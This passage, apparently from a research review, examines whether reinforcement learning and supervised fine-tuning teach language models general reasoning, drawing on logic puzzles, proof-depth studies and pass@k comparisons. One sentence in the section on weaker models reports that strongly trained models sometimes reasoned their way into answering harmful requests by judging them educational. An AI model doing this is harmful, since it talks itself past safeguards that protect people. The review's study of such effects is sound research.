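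They also looked for signs of the method inside Llama. They fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal signals to tell 200 true statements about puzzles from 200 false ones. The classifier was almost perfect in the middle layers, and for puzzles with more people the distinction emerged in later layers, as if these took more computation. They scored the classifier on the same 400 statements they had fitted it to, which inflates its accuracy, but it did much worse on the signals of the model before fine-tuning.

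Some of the improvement may have little to do with logic. Llama's accuracy rose even when every training answer was wrong. To make a wrong answer, Xie and colleagues changed the roles of a randomly chosen number of people, from one to all. They suggest the model learned from the roles that were still right. But if every number was equally likely, a five-person answer had only two correct roles on average, fewer than guessing would give. Learning to state an answer in the expected form could account for part of the gain. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model, improved when up to half of the answers were wrong, but not when all of them were.

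Training on worked solutions gave a similar result. GPT-4o-mini improved even when the steps were shuffled or one step came from another puzzle. It improved most with correct solutions and least with shuffled ones, so the logical order mattered, but the model could still learn something from the puzzles and answers when the steps were out of order.

SFT seems to have taught these models to solve one type of puzzle at several sizes, using a method that assumes "knight" has its usual meaning.

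### Longer proofs

Adding people to a puzzle is one way to make a logic problem longer. Chains of inference are a cleaner test of whether a model has learned a rule, because the model has to apply the same rule repeatedly.

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, found that RL could not extend a chain by one step. They built small models of about 45 million parameters from scratch, so they knew everything the models had seen. Each step of a problem uses a fixed table to replace every character in a string, so that TSKE3 becomes 4EUOT. After pretraining on one- and two-step problems, SFT on the same lengths, and GRPO, the models solved no three-step problems. When three-step problems made up 2.5% to 33.3% of pretraining, accuracy on them rose by 8 to 39 points.

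GRPO's formula predicts its complete failure, since a group of attempts with no successes gives no training signal. The experiment provides less evidence about deduction. The problem never states the table, so the model has to store it in its weights and never applies a rule it has just read. These models had also never seen a chain of more than two steps of any kind, while a large language model's pretraining text contains arguments of many lengths.

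RL increased the length of the reasoning chains that models could solve much more when the models already had some success with such chains before training. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) used word problems in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* in which each person's quantity depends on the previous person's. For example, Joshua has 29 metres of rope, which is 5 more than Alex has. They trained models with GRPO on problems of one to five steps and tested them on problems of up to 18 steps. Each cell in the table gives accuracy before and after training.

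| Model | 5 steps | 10 steps | 11 to 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39% → 90% | 5% → 60% | 3% → 27% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75% → 98% | 62% → 94% | 44% → 87% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 66% → 80% | 33% → 53% | 20% → 28% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98% → 98% | 83% → 88% | 69% → 75% |

The gains extend beyond the training lengths, which would be surprising if the models had learned only task-specific patterns. Mordig and colleagues nevertheless take the fall in accuracy on longer problems as a sign that models struggle to learn the underlying rules. Some of that fall is unavoidable because longer problems leave more room for slips. If every step is equally reliable, a model that solves 98% of five-step problems should solve about 96% of ten-step problems (0.98²), and the trained Llama-3B solved 94%. On problems of 11 to 18 steps, it should have averaged about 94% but got 87%, a slightly larger fall than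 ordinary slips would explain. The trained Llama-1B should have solved 81% of ten-step problems but solved only 60%. The larger model's skill therefore extends well past its training lengths, while the smaller model's weakens sooner. These results don't establish that RL created the skill, because both models could already solve some ten-step problems before RL.

Another set of problems in the same study shows why greater length alone can be a weak test. The model must find the total that several people own, which it can do at any length by adding up every number in the text, without following who owns what. After training on problems with at most ten people, Llama-1B's accuracy on problems with 16 to 19 people rose from 0% to 53%.

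*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses problems designed to rule out shortcuts of this kind. Its program, ScaleLogic, gives a model a shuffled list of facts and rules and four possible conclusions, only one of which follows. ScaleLogic builds a proof of the same depth for each conclusion, then breaks three of the proofs by deleting or reversing one premise in each, so counting rules doesn't reveal the answer. The words are random strings, new for every problem. Another program checked 1,000 problems from each version and found no wrong labels.

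The program can also vary the logic. The simplest version has only "if … then" rules about a single person. Richer versions add "and", then "not", then "or", and finally rules that apply to anyone. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with RL, rewarding only the final answer, and counted the training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy on new problems. The number grew as a power of the proof depth D:

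training steps ∝ D^γ

The exponent γ was 1.05 for the simplest logic and 2.60 for the richest, so doubling the depth about doubled the training needed in the simplest logic and increased it about sixfold in the richest. Wang and colleagues also added the phrases "and True" and "or False" to the simplest rules, which makes them look like the richer ones without changing what can be inferred from them. Training took only slightly longer, so the difficulty came mostly from the logic rather than the unfamiliar wording.

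A model that is learning a general rule may still need more training for each increase in depth, because longer proofs require greater reliability at each step. To complete a chain 90% of the time, a model has to get each step right about 98.3% of the time over six steps and 99.1% over twelve, so doubling the depth roughly halves the allowable error rate per step. The results in the simplest logic are consistent with a model that has the right rule and is becoming more reliable at applying it. The steeper growth in training for the richer logics suggests that the model also has to learn how to search, for instance when it must establish several conditions before using a rule.

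Models trained on deeper proofs could also solve deeper unseen problems, but only up to a point. The two models trained on the deepest proofs in the richest logic, up to 12 and 14 steps, did no better than guessing at about three times their training depth. Each response could be up to 32,768 tokens long, so the length limit is unlikely to be the main cause. Six leading models from other developers, without ScaleLogic training, also did much worse on the deepest problems.

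### Training on proofs or on rewards

Wang and colleagues then compared RL with SFT on the same 8-step problems in the richest logic. The SFT model saw each of 100,000 correct, program-written proofs twice, so it trained on as many texts as the RL model. Two further runs kept the RL method but rewarded either the layout of the answer or nothing in particular. The table gives accuracy on new logic problems, the average score on eight mathematics and science tests, and the score on one of those tests, GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four choices each.

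| Training | New logic problems | Eight outside tests | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% | 42.6% |
| SFT on proofs | 97.3% | 24.1% | 9.2% |
| RL, correct answers rewarded | 90.3% | 55.7% | 46.3% |
| RL, correct layout rewarded | 37.4% | 49.4% | 44.1% |
| RL, random rewards | 32.2% | 48.1% | 43.6% |

Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math's performance on familiar competition problems in the earlier experiments, but they didn't help on these logic problems. The 56-point gain here must therefore have come from rewarding correct answers.

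SFT did better than RL on the logic problems and far worse on everything else, which Wang and colleagues attribute to severe specialisation and forgetting. The SFT model scored 9.2% on GPQA-Diamond, where choosing at random would score 25%, so it probably failed to give an answer in the required form much of the time. SFT had taught it to write short proofs in a fixed style, and it may have kept doing so when the question called for something else. The fall in scores shows that the training damaged other abilities, but not that the model failed to learn the rules of the logic problems.

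An audit of the models' written reasoning suggests that training did teach them rules of inference. Wang and colleagues took every attempt with a correct answer, extracted the statements the model made, and used a theorem prover to check whether each one followed from the premises. In the SFT model's attempts, 98.2% of the statements did, compared with 94.6% in the RL model's. The statements before the answer were enough to prove it in 97.7% of the SFT model's correct attempts and 89.4% of the RL model's, so both models mostly derived their answers rather than guessing. The SFT model averaged 6.6 statements per attempt and the RL model 50.5, presumably because the RL model explored more before finding a proof. The audit covered only the proof depth the models had trained on, so it doesn't show which would do better on deeper proofs.

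Mordig and colleagues did test SFT on harder problems than those in training, and it performed poorly. On the problems about totals and on knights-and-knaves puzzles, SFT sometimes left models less accurate than before training, while GRPO generally helped models that already had some ability. For the puzzles, the GRPO runs used a reward from *Logic-RL* (2025), an earlier RL study of knights and knaves, which scores both the layout and the answer. The comparison isn't entirely fair to SFT, because they trained only a small set of added parameters (LoRA) in the SFT runs but the whole model in the RL runs. The SFT solutions also came from a program and followed a rigid template.

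Mordig and colleagues' result for knights and knaves seems to conflict with that of Xie and colleagues, who found that SFT helped on larger puzzles. The models' initial abilities may explain the difference. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned models that did badly on large puzzles, so even a partly reliable method was an improvement. Some of the newer models that Mordig and colleagues used could already reason through a puzzle in their own way, and fine-tuning on a template may have replaced that with a worse method.

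The choice of logic also affected how much RL improved performance on outside tests. After about 100 steps of RL in each version of ScaleLogic, the average gain on the eight tests ranged from 2.3 points for the simplest logic to 6.3 for the richest, and a longer run in the richest logic gained 10.7. The richest logic gives a model practice with more kinds of inference. But in the 8-step run, RL also lengthened the model's responses from about 1,700 tokens to 5,600, and working at greater length could raise scores on many tests even if the model learned no new rules.

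### Rewarding valid proofs

Rewarding a model for its final answer can reinforce an invalid proof that happens to reach the right answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, tried to prevent this by checking the proofs with Lean, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid. They translated each problem into Lean's language. Before answering, the model wrote three arguments: that the statement is true, that it's false, and that the premises don't settle it. The first two included a formal proof if the model claimed to have one.

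The whole response earns the usual reward for a correct answer in the right layout. Each argument also earns its own reward, based on whether it reaches the right verdict, whether Lean accepts its proof, and whether it agrees with the final answer. This reward changes only the probabilities of the tokens in that argument, so training can encourage a correct answer while discouraging a bad proof in the same response. At test time, the model can revise a rejected proof up to three times using Lean's error messages.

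For Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on six logic datasets rose from 80.7% to 96.5%, but training produced only a small part of the increase.

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary problems, no training | 80.7% |
| Problems with a Lean translation, no training | 90.0% |
| Translation and GRPO with random rewards | 91.9% |
| Translation and GRPO with answer rewards | 92.7% |
| Translation and GRPO with a separate reward for each argument | 93.7% |
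| The same, with repairs at test time | 96.5% |

The translation alone added 9.3 points. Training with answer rewards scored only 0.8 points higher than training with random rewards. With 1,700 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Rewarding the arguments separately added another point. The full system helped weaker models more, raising Qwen3-4B from 76.7% to 90.4% and Llama-3.1-8B from 56.5% to 67.4%. These gains also include the test-time repairs, so they don't show how much the training contributed.

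The proof rewards did influence what the model learned. When Chen and colleagues swapped the rewards for the "true" and "false" arguments, accuracy fell to 72.8%. When they applied each reward to a random stretch of text of the same length, accuracy was 86.9%. Misplacing the rewards therefore greatly reduces accuracy, although placing them correctly is only modestly better than rewarding the answer.

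There is little evidence that this benefit reflects more general deduction. The training and test problems came from the same six datasets. When the models had to answer without writing any reasoning, the full method beat the best alternative by less than one point on average for all three models. Formal proofs also remained difficult. Lean accepted 42.3% of them at first and 76.4% after repeated repairs, though it also rejects sound arguments that contain mistakes in notation.

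### Why some training worked better

One difference between the successes and the failures is whether the model could already solve some of the harder problems. The models that Ni and colleagues built never solved a three-step problem, so RL had nothing to reinforce. Llama-1B started out solving 5% of ten-step problems, and RL on shorter ones raised that to 60%. The mix of training problems matters for the same reason. In a version of ScaleLogic with "if" and "and", when models trained only on the deepest problems, the amount of training needed rose steeply with depth, with an exponent of 2.36. Training on a mixture of depths lowered the exponent to 1.70, and starting with shallow problems and gradually adding deeper ones lowered it to 1.33.

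Mordig and colleagues, by contrast, tried several training orders, including easy to hard and hard to easy, and found no consistent benefit over a random mixture. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues measured how quickly a model reached a set level of accuracy, while Mordig and colleagues compared accuracy after a fixed amount of training. A good order may save training time without leading the model to a better method.

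Results also depend on whether a model can use shortcuts. BERT could do well by using the number of rules, and a model can total a list of possessions without reading who owns them. The ScaleLogic models had less opportunity to use shortcuts, and in the audit, most of their correct answers had a valid derivation. Writing out the steps probably helped too, but it can't be essential for every kind of generalisation, since GPT-4o-mini learned to solve new knights-and-knaves puzzles from answers alone.

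The training problems also differ in what stays the same from one to the next. In knights and knaves, knights told the truth in every training puzzle, so a model never needed to read the definition, and accuracy collapsed when the definition changed. The string problems used the same table throughout. In ScaleLogic, every problem has its own rules about its own invented words, and a model can't solve it reliably without reading those rules. But the meanings of "if", "and" and "not" never change, so ScaleLogic can teach a model only to apply familiar kinds of inference to new premises. Finding out whether a model trained this way could follow an unfamiliar rule of inference stated in the problem would take another test, like the one in which knights became liars.

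## Does reinforcement learning generalise where supervised fine-tuning memorises?

In the ScaleLogic experiment, SFT on proofs made a model very good at its training task but much worse at most others, while RL on the same problems did not cause this decline. The result is consistent with the claim that SFT memorises and RL generalises, which comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). That study trained a model in both ways and then changed the rules of its tasks. When later studies gave SFT more data, better data or more training time, the gap between SFT and RL narrowed.

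### A card game and a city walk

In the card game, the model sees four cards and must write an equation that equals 24 and uses each card's number once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt always states the rule, so a model that applies what it reads should handle either version. Given a king, a 6, a 5 and a 3, the model could answer 10 + 6 + 5 + 3 during training. In the test, that sum would be 27, so the model would need something like (13 − 5) × (6 − 3).

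In the other task, the model follows written instructions through city streets and chooses an action at each step. It trained with compass directions, such as "northeast", and then had to use relative ones, such as "slightly left". Both tasks have a text version and a version with images. Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts text and images. The table gives its percentage accuracy under the new rules, measured per step for navigation.

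| Task under the new rule | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

RL improved performance under the unseen rule every time, and SFT worsened it every time. But SFT's losses account for most of the gap between the methods, 70% in the text card game and 88% in text navigation. RL gained only 3.5 points in the text card game, and the trained model still failed 85% of the time, so it had hardly learned to apply whatever values the prompt gave.

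Choosing at random among the four relative directions would probably have scored higher than SFT's 1.3%, which suggests that the model kept answering with compass directions. The models fine-tuned on knights and knaves may have made a similar mistake when they failed almost every puzzle with the roles redefined. Keeping to the old rule is a real failure, since the prompt stated the new one, but a model could do this and still understand the route.

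The two methods also gave the model different practice. In the RL runs, a program checked each attempt and returned a message, and the model could then try again. Chu and colleagues found that allowing more of these rounds improved generalisation. Every RL run started from a model already trained with some SFT, because they found that without it the model's output was too irregular for RL to work. The experiment therefore compares SFT alone with SFT followed by RL.

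### Training only on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked for the same contrast in ordinary mathematical training. They first examined more than 20 released models, dividing each model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics. This ratio was consistently higher for the RL models. However, it gives great weight to tests on which the base model did badly. A rise from 10.7% to 68.6% counts as a gain of 541%, and one from 42.6% to 55.9% as a gain of 31%. Like the models in DeduCE, the released models also differ in many ways besides the training method.

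In a more informative controlled experiment, Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, once with SFT and once with RL. For SFT, they used solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B and kept only those with correct answers. For RL, they used GRPO and supplied only the answers. They then ran four tests of each kind.

| Average score | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
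| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning (conversation, instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper gives an average of 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0. SFT's gain in that row comes almost entirely from ACPBench, the planning test, where the base model scored only 10.7%. On the other three tests, SFT raised the average from 36.6 to 37.5, and RL raised it to 46.2. RL therefore transferred better in this study even on other reasoning, where SFT seemed to do well.

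SFT's losses in the last row are harder to interpret. On HaluEval, which asks for a yes-or-no judgement on whether an answer contains made-up information, the SFT model scored 2.3%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model probably failed to answer in the required form most of the time, like the ScaleLogic SFT model on GPQA-Diamond. The base model scored only 35.7%. RL's lead on such tests may therefore come partly from answering in the expected form.

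### Whose text the model learns from

In the ICML 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues changed their explanation and now credit on-policy training, in which the model trains on text it generated itself. They find that this helps whether the training signal comes from RL or from supervised learning. Ordinary comparisons of SFT with RL change both the source of the text and the training signal.

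Two experiments with other aims support them. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares two versions of SFT meant to make models solve problems in fewer words. One kept drawing new training solutions from the current model, and the other trained in seven rounds on fixed sets. The first quickly shortened the solutions and kept its accuracy, while the second shortened them only modestly and lost a good deal of accuracy.

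*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies models that learn one task after another. Plain SFT lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores on earlier tasks by an average of 13.93 points. Mixing in the model's own outputs on earlier tasks, with a 10% budget, cut the drop to 0.65 points. With a 1% budget, the drop was 2.29 points, 46% smaller than with a well-tuned version of ordinary replay. Both results are about keeping abilities a model already has, which is only half of the slogan's claim about RL.

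The most careful test of the explanation found less support for it. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* trained a student model to learn from a stronger teacher and separately varied three things: the source of the text, the size of the updates, and the penalty for differing from the teacher. Of the two common penalties, forward KL is large where the teacher gives a token high probability and the student gives it low probability, while reverse KL is large where the student gives high probability to a token that the teacher gives low probability.

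With forward KL, results were strong and stable whoever wrote the text, but with reverse KL the student did better on its own text. The size of the updates determined how much the student forgot. SFT on a teacher's solutions works like training with forward KL, so on this evidence it shouldn't lose much merely because the teacher wrote them. Training on the student's own text did, however, improve results with both kinds of KL on harder versions of Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, much as in the card game. This advantage did not reliably last after RL.

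If the benefit comes from on-policy text, researchers can also make SFT data more on-policy without RL. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) keeps the SFT loss and uses sampling to turn outside solutions into text more like the model's own.

### Longer training on a teacher's solutions

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, considered the simpler possibility that researchers had stopped SFT too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 correct mathematics solutions from Qwen3-32B, nearly the same set-up as Huan and colleagues. As in earlier work, one pass through the data improved mathematics scores a lot, while scores on other tests rose a little or fell.

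Ren and colleagues then continued training to eight passes. Scores in programming, science and following instructions often dipped at first, then rose above the starting level. Early in training, the models wrote very long responses in which they kept exploring dead ends. Later they wrote shorter responses and reached more correct answers. The researchers also saw the dip and recovery in Granite-4.1-8B-Base, a model from another family, and when they kept the learning rate constant.

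The table sets their gains beside those of Huan and colleagues, in points above the base model as each team measured it.

| Test | Huan: SFT | Huan: RL | Ren: SFT, one pass | Ren: SFT, eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +39.0 | +42.7 | +33.3 | +51.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −7.8 | +10.9 | +7.9 | +17.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | +13.3 | +15.1 | +2.7 | +19.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −26.9 | +0.8 | −4.4 | +4.7 |
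| HaluEval (spotting made-up answers) | −33.4 | +5.0 | +20.5 | +18.1 |

Eight passes of SFT gained more than RL on every test, which shows that SFT on a teacher's mathematics can help with other tasks. It doesn't show that SFT is the better method, because the two teams used different problems and testing procedures, and Huan and colleagues might have got more from a longer RL run.

On HaluEval, the odd row in the table, the same base model with the same teacher lost 33 points in one study and gained 20 in the other, even after a single pass. Short training can't explain this difference, so some detail of the training data or the testing must. This strengthens the suspicion that Huan and colleagues measured a problem with the form of the answers.

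Ren and colleagues tested whether more passes help only because the model processes more text. They compared eight passes over about 2,500 solutions with one pass over all 20,480, so both runs had the same number of updates and about the same amount of text. The model trained with repetition scored higher, at 61.7% to 48.0% on AIME and 59.9% to 46.8% on GPQA-Diamond. The smaller set should have been easier to memorise, yet it led to better transfer. Scores outside mathematics fell broadly only when training combined a high, constant learning rate with 16 passes.

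The content of the solutions mattered too. Training on NuminaMath, a set of lower-quality solutions, lowered Qwen3-14B-Base's programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training on long worked solutions to Countdown games raised its AIME score from 14.7% to 41.7% and its GPQA-Diamond score from 44.1% to 53.0%, although Countdown involves only simple arithmetic and no science. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model learned ways of working, such as checking a result and going back when an approach fails. When they trained it on only the final write-ups of the mathematics solutions, without the long reasoning, its AIME score rose to just 17.0%.

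This may explain part of what Chu and colleagues found. Their card game is similar to Countdown, but the SFT data for it contained no long reasoning, according to Ren and colleagues. Training a model to go straight from cards to an equation does little to teach it to work out what a king is worth. However, Ren and colleagues didn't change the rules of Countdown, so their results don't show whether long solutions would have prevented that failure.

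Weaker models gained less from the same data. Training on Countdown solutions raised InternLM2.5-20B-Base's AIME score only from 1.7% to 2.3%, and training on mathematics solutions raised Qwen3-8B-Base's programming score from 29.1% to 31.0%. Ren and colleagues think that weaker models copy the length of the reasoning without its method. Strong models, however, became less safe, because they sometimes reasoned their way into answering a harmful request, for example by deciding that it served an educational purpose.

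### Matching the number of attempts

In most comparisons, RL also has the advantage of using many attempts at each problem, while SFT gets one solution. Hou and colleagues tried to remove this advantage. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,400 mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem, and its average score on 12 tests outside mathematics rose from 33.8 to 43.8. They then fine-tuned copies of the base model on solutions to the same problems, some from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and others from the RL-trained model.

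At first they used one correct solution per problem. In the largest version, they matched the attempts from RL training problem by problem, using 39,623 correct attempts and 98,641 wrong ones (138,264 in total).

| Source of the SFT solutions | One per problem | Matched to RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B only | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| 10% RL model, 90% Qwen3-14B | 36.7 | 41.3 |
| 50% RL model, 50% Qwen3-14B | 35.4 | 42.9 |
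| 90% RL model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| RL model only | 38.7 | 43.7 |

The best mixture beat RL by 0.6 points. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and Hou and colleagues trained each model only once, so another run could reverse the order. In a repeat with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5. The results support the claim that SFT can equal RL on these tests, but not that it does better.

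The extra computing did not cause the improvement. Three passes over the 39,623 correct attempts took nearly as much computing as one pass over the full set, but the general scores were lower. This result and Ren and colleagues' finding that repetition is more useful than variety can both hold, although they seem to conflict. Hou and colleagues' full set contains each problem about eight times, with a different attempt each time, so it provides both repetition and variety.

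SFT matched RL only by training largely on solutions from a model that had already gone through RL. These made up 90% of the best data, or 50% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Building the one-solution sets required completing the RL run first, then sampling up to 128 more attempts per problem. The experiment is good evidence against the view that the SFT loss itself makes a model memorise, since a model trained with that loss reproduced nearly all of RL's gains. It doesn't show that SFT could have achieved those gains without RL. When trained on the same number of solutions, all from Qwen3-14B, SFT gained 2.9 points, compared with 10 for RL.

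It is also strange that wrong attempts helped, because SFT trains a model to reproduce them, whereas GRPO makes them less likely. Wrong attempts made up 71% of the matched data. Hou and colleagues suggest that they still contain many correct steps. Yu and colleagues similarly observe in their survey of the field that solutions paraphrased by a language model can be better training data than hand-written ones, even when they contain errors. Another possibility is that the extra attempts mainly taught the model how to set out a response.

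### Scores below guessing

The scores on individual tests make that possibility hard to dismiss. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning with up to ten choices per question, so guessing should score around 10%. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem, the model scored 1.1%. As with HaluEval, it most likely gave answers in a form the scoring program didn't recognise, or ran out of space before answering. The same thing happened on MMLU-Pro+, a variant. The last column of the table excludes both tests.

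| Training, one solution per problem for SFT | All 12 tests | MMLU-Pro | The other ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 9.2 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 45.7 | 44.7 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's solutions | 34.9 | 1.1 | 41.7 |
| SFT, RL model's solutions | 38.7 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70% RL model and 30% Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 21.3 | 44.5 |

On the other ten tests, SFT on the best mixture was already within 0.2 points of RL with a single solution per problem, and SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions was only 3 points behind. The two MMLU-Pro tests accounted for about 70% of the gap between RL and SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions. The benefit of matching the data may also be mostly a matter of form. With the larger set, the average for the model trained on the RL model's solutions rose from 38.7 to 43.7. Raising its two MMLU-Pro scores to RL's level would alone have added 3.7 of those 5 points.

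RL's gain should be treated with the same caution. Nearly nine tenths of it came from four of the 12 tests: the two MMLU-Pro tests, ACPBench, and BIG-Bench Hard. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, the base model scored 10.9% and the RL model 42.9%. On the remaining eight tests, RL added 1.7 points on average. Hou and colleagues tested every model with a chat template, and Wu and colleagues had found that such templates make Qwen's base models look much weaker than they are. RL on mathematics may have taught the model to reason better about science and planning, but a good part of the gain could come from giving answers in a form that the scoring program could read.

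### Rare methods

Hou and colleagues attribute the effect of more data to larger sets including more of the rare ways to solve a problem. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each attempt, such as "parity arguments" or "Vieta's formulas", which produced a list of 138 methods. One solution per problem from the RL model covered 101 of them, eight per problem covered 132, and the attempts made during RL covered 137. They count a method as covered only if it appears at least 100 times, so a set eight times as large will cover more methods even if the mix of methods stays the same.

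They also prove a theorem about a much simpler model. Suppose each kind of question has K correct methods, and each method has a clue that points to it. Training questions contain clues to all the methods, so any method works, but one method is common in the SFT solutions and the rest are rare. The test questions contain a clue to only one method. RL rewards every correct answer equally, so the model learns to use all the clues equally and can follow whichever one appears in the test. SFT copies the frequencies in its data, so the model learns to look mainly for the common clue.

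Under the theorem, when K is large, SFT works on a method that makes up at least 1/log K of its data, but succeeds at most half the time on methods that make up no more than 1/K. If K were 100, these thresholds would be about 22% and 1%. On this account, an SFT model fails on new problems because its training solutions rarely used the method those problems need.

Two assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to real models. The simple model starts out equally likely to use any method, so RL finds all of them at once. A real base model is already more likely to use some methods and may never sample others. The theorem also depends on each method's share of the data, but adding more solutions from the same source usually increases the number of examples without changing those shares. The theorem is therefore a better explanation of why SFT might neglect rare methods than of why a larger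 dataset would help.

Hou and colleagues provide some direct evidence from an experiment in which they removed the rare methods from a training set and compared the resulting model with one trained on ordinary data. On MMLU-Pro, the ordinary model used rare methods 550 times and reached a correct answer in 108 of those cases, while the other model used them 455 times and was correct in 40. The ordinary model therefore used rare methods only 21% more often but had nearly three times as many successes, so most of the difference must come from answering correctly more often when it used them. Part of that improvement could again come from giving answers in the right form.

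### Leaving out the hardest examples

RL also differs from SFT in which problems it learns from. GRPO gets no direct signal from problems that the model always fails, but SFT trains on their solutions. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, think RL generalises better because of this accidental filter. They worked with vision-language models, which take images and text. The model tried each training example eight times. They called an example easy if every attempt succeeded, hard if every attempt failed, and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT on equal numbers of each.

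In one task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned to name the object in a photograph. Training on hard examples raised its accuracy by 7.1 points on ordinary photographs but lowered it by 14.1 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, drawings and other artistic depictions of objects. Training on medium-difficulty examples raised accuracy by 7.3 points on photographs and slightly on ImageNet-R. Lu and colleagues report that SFT without the hard examples generalises better than GRPO and uses less compute.

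Naming objects takes little deduction, and the effect was much weaker when the model had to locate an object from a description. In that task, hard examples changed its scores on unfamiliar data by only +0.4 and −1.0 points. But Hou and colleagues found a similar effect in mathematics. When they removed the problems that RL had never solved, leaving about 10,000, SFT did as well in mathematics as before and better on the general tests. Training on solutions far beyond a model's ability may teach it to imitate steps it can't follow, a habit it then carries to other problems.

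### Differences that remain with matched data

With equal numbers of attempts, SFT on a stronger model's solutions still scored lower than RL, by 7.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 for Qwen3-8B-Base. The form of the answers probably explains part of this gap. Longer training might narrow it further, since Ren and colleagues got wide transfer from a teacher's solutions with a larger base model. The gap closed when most of the solutions came from the RL-trained model, so the rest of it is mainly due to the source of the training text.

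RL's other advantage is that it produces its own solutions, and matching the data can't remove this. RL needs only problems and a way to check answers, and the text it learns from automatically suits the model and excludes problems that are too hard for it. SFT can have all of these benefits if someone prepares its data to provide them, but the best-matched data so far came from RL.

Errors in the experiments can also look like differences between the methods. Yu and colleagues report that bugs in training frameworks distorted some comparisons involving SFT followed by RL. A faulty SFT run looks like a method that generalises badly, and an average can easily hide a fault of some kind, as with the scores of 1% and 2%.

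The original finding about changed rules has had the least scrutiny. Hou and colleagues tested their models on new subjects, as did Ren and colleagues, but neither team redefined a term between training and testing. Chu and colleagues' SFT model went wrong because it ignored a definition in the prompt. A model trained on many varied solutions, all written under one rule, might also ignore such a definition.

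## Does reinforcement learning add new solutions or make existing ones likelier?

RL trains a model only on its own attempts, so it isn't obvious how the model could learn a solution it couldn't already produce. To test whether it does, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If RL only makes existing solutions more likely, the starting model should catch up as k grows. The starting model usually caught up and often overtook the RL model.

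### One attempt against hundreds

In mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared four base models, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, with versions that another group had trained using GRPO. They used six tests and allowed up to 1,024 attempts (k) per problem. The RL versions led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two stronger RL models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, began nearly 30 points ahead on the 2024 AIME but also lost their lead as k increased. The pattern was similar for programming and for mathematics with images.

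The RL models also solved few problems that their starting models had not. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its RL version solved 19, all of which Qwen2.5-7B had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the RL model solved 20, and the starting model had solved 19 of those.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems. The table shows its percentage scores under GRPO, both on those problems and on 821 new ones from the same collection.

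| GRPO steps | Training problems, k = 1 | Training problems, k = 256 | New problems, k = 1 | New problems, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Single-attempt accuracy on new problems nearly tripled, while the share of problems solved in 256 attempts fell by 5 points. Most of that fall came late in training. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, with GRPO at 150 steps, the trained models solved between 67.0% and 69.7% of the new problems in 256 attempts. Some slightly beat the base model on these problems, and all six did on MATH-500. These results better support the claim that RL adds little to what a model can solve than the claim that RL always reduces it.

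Pass@k can detect new abilities. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, scored well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can give a model reasoning abilities that its base model lacks, but that RL, as currently practised, can't. They also report that the base model assigns fairly high probability to the RL model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

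### How training loses solutions

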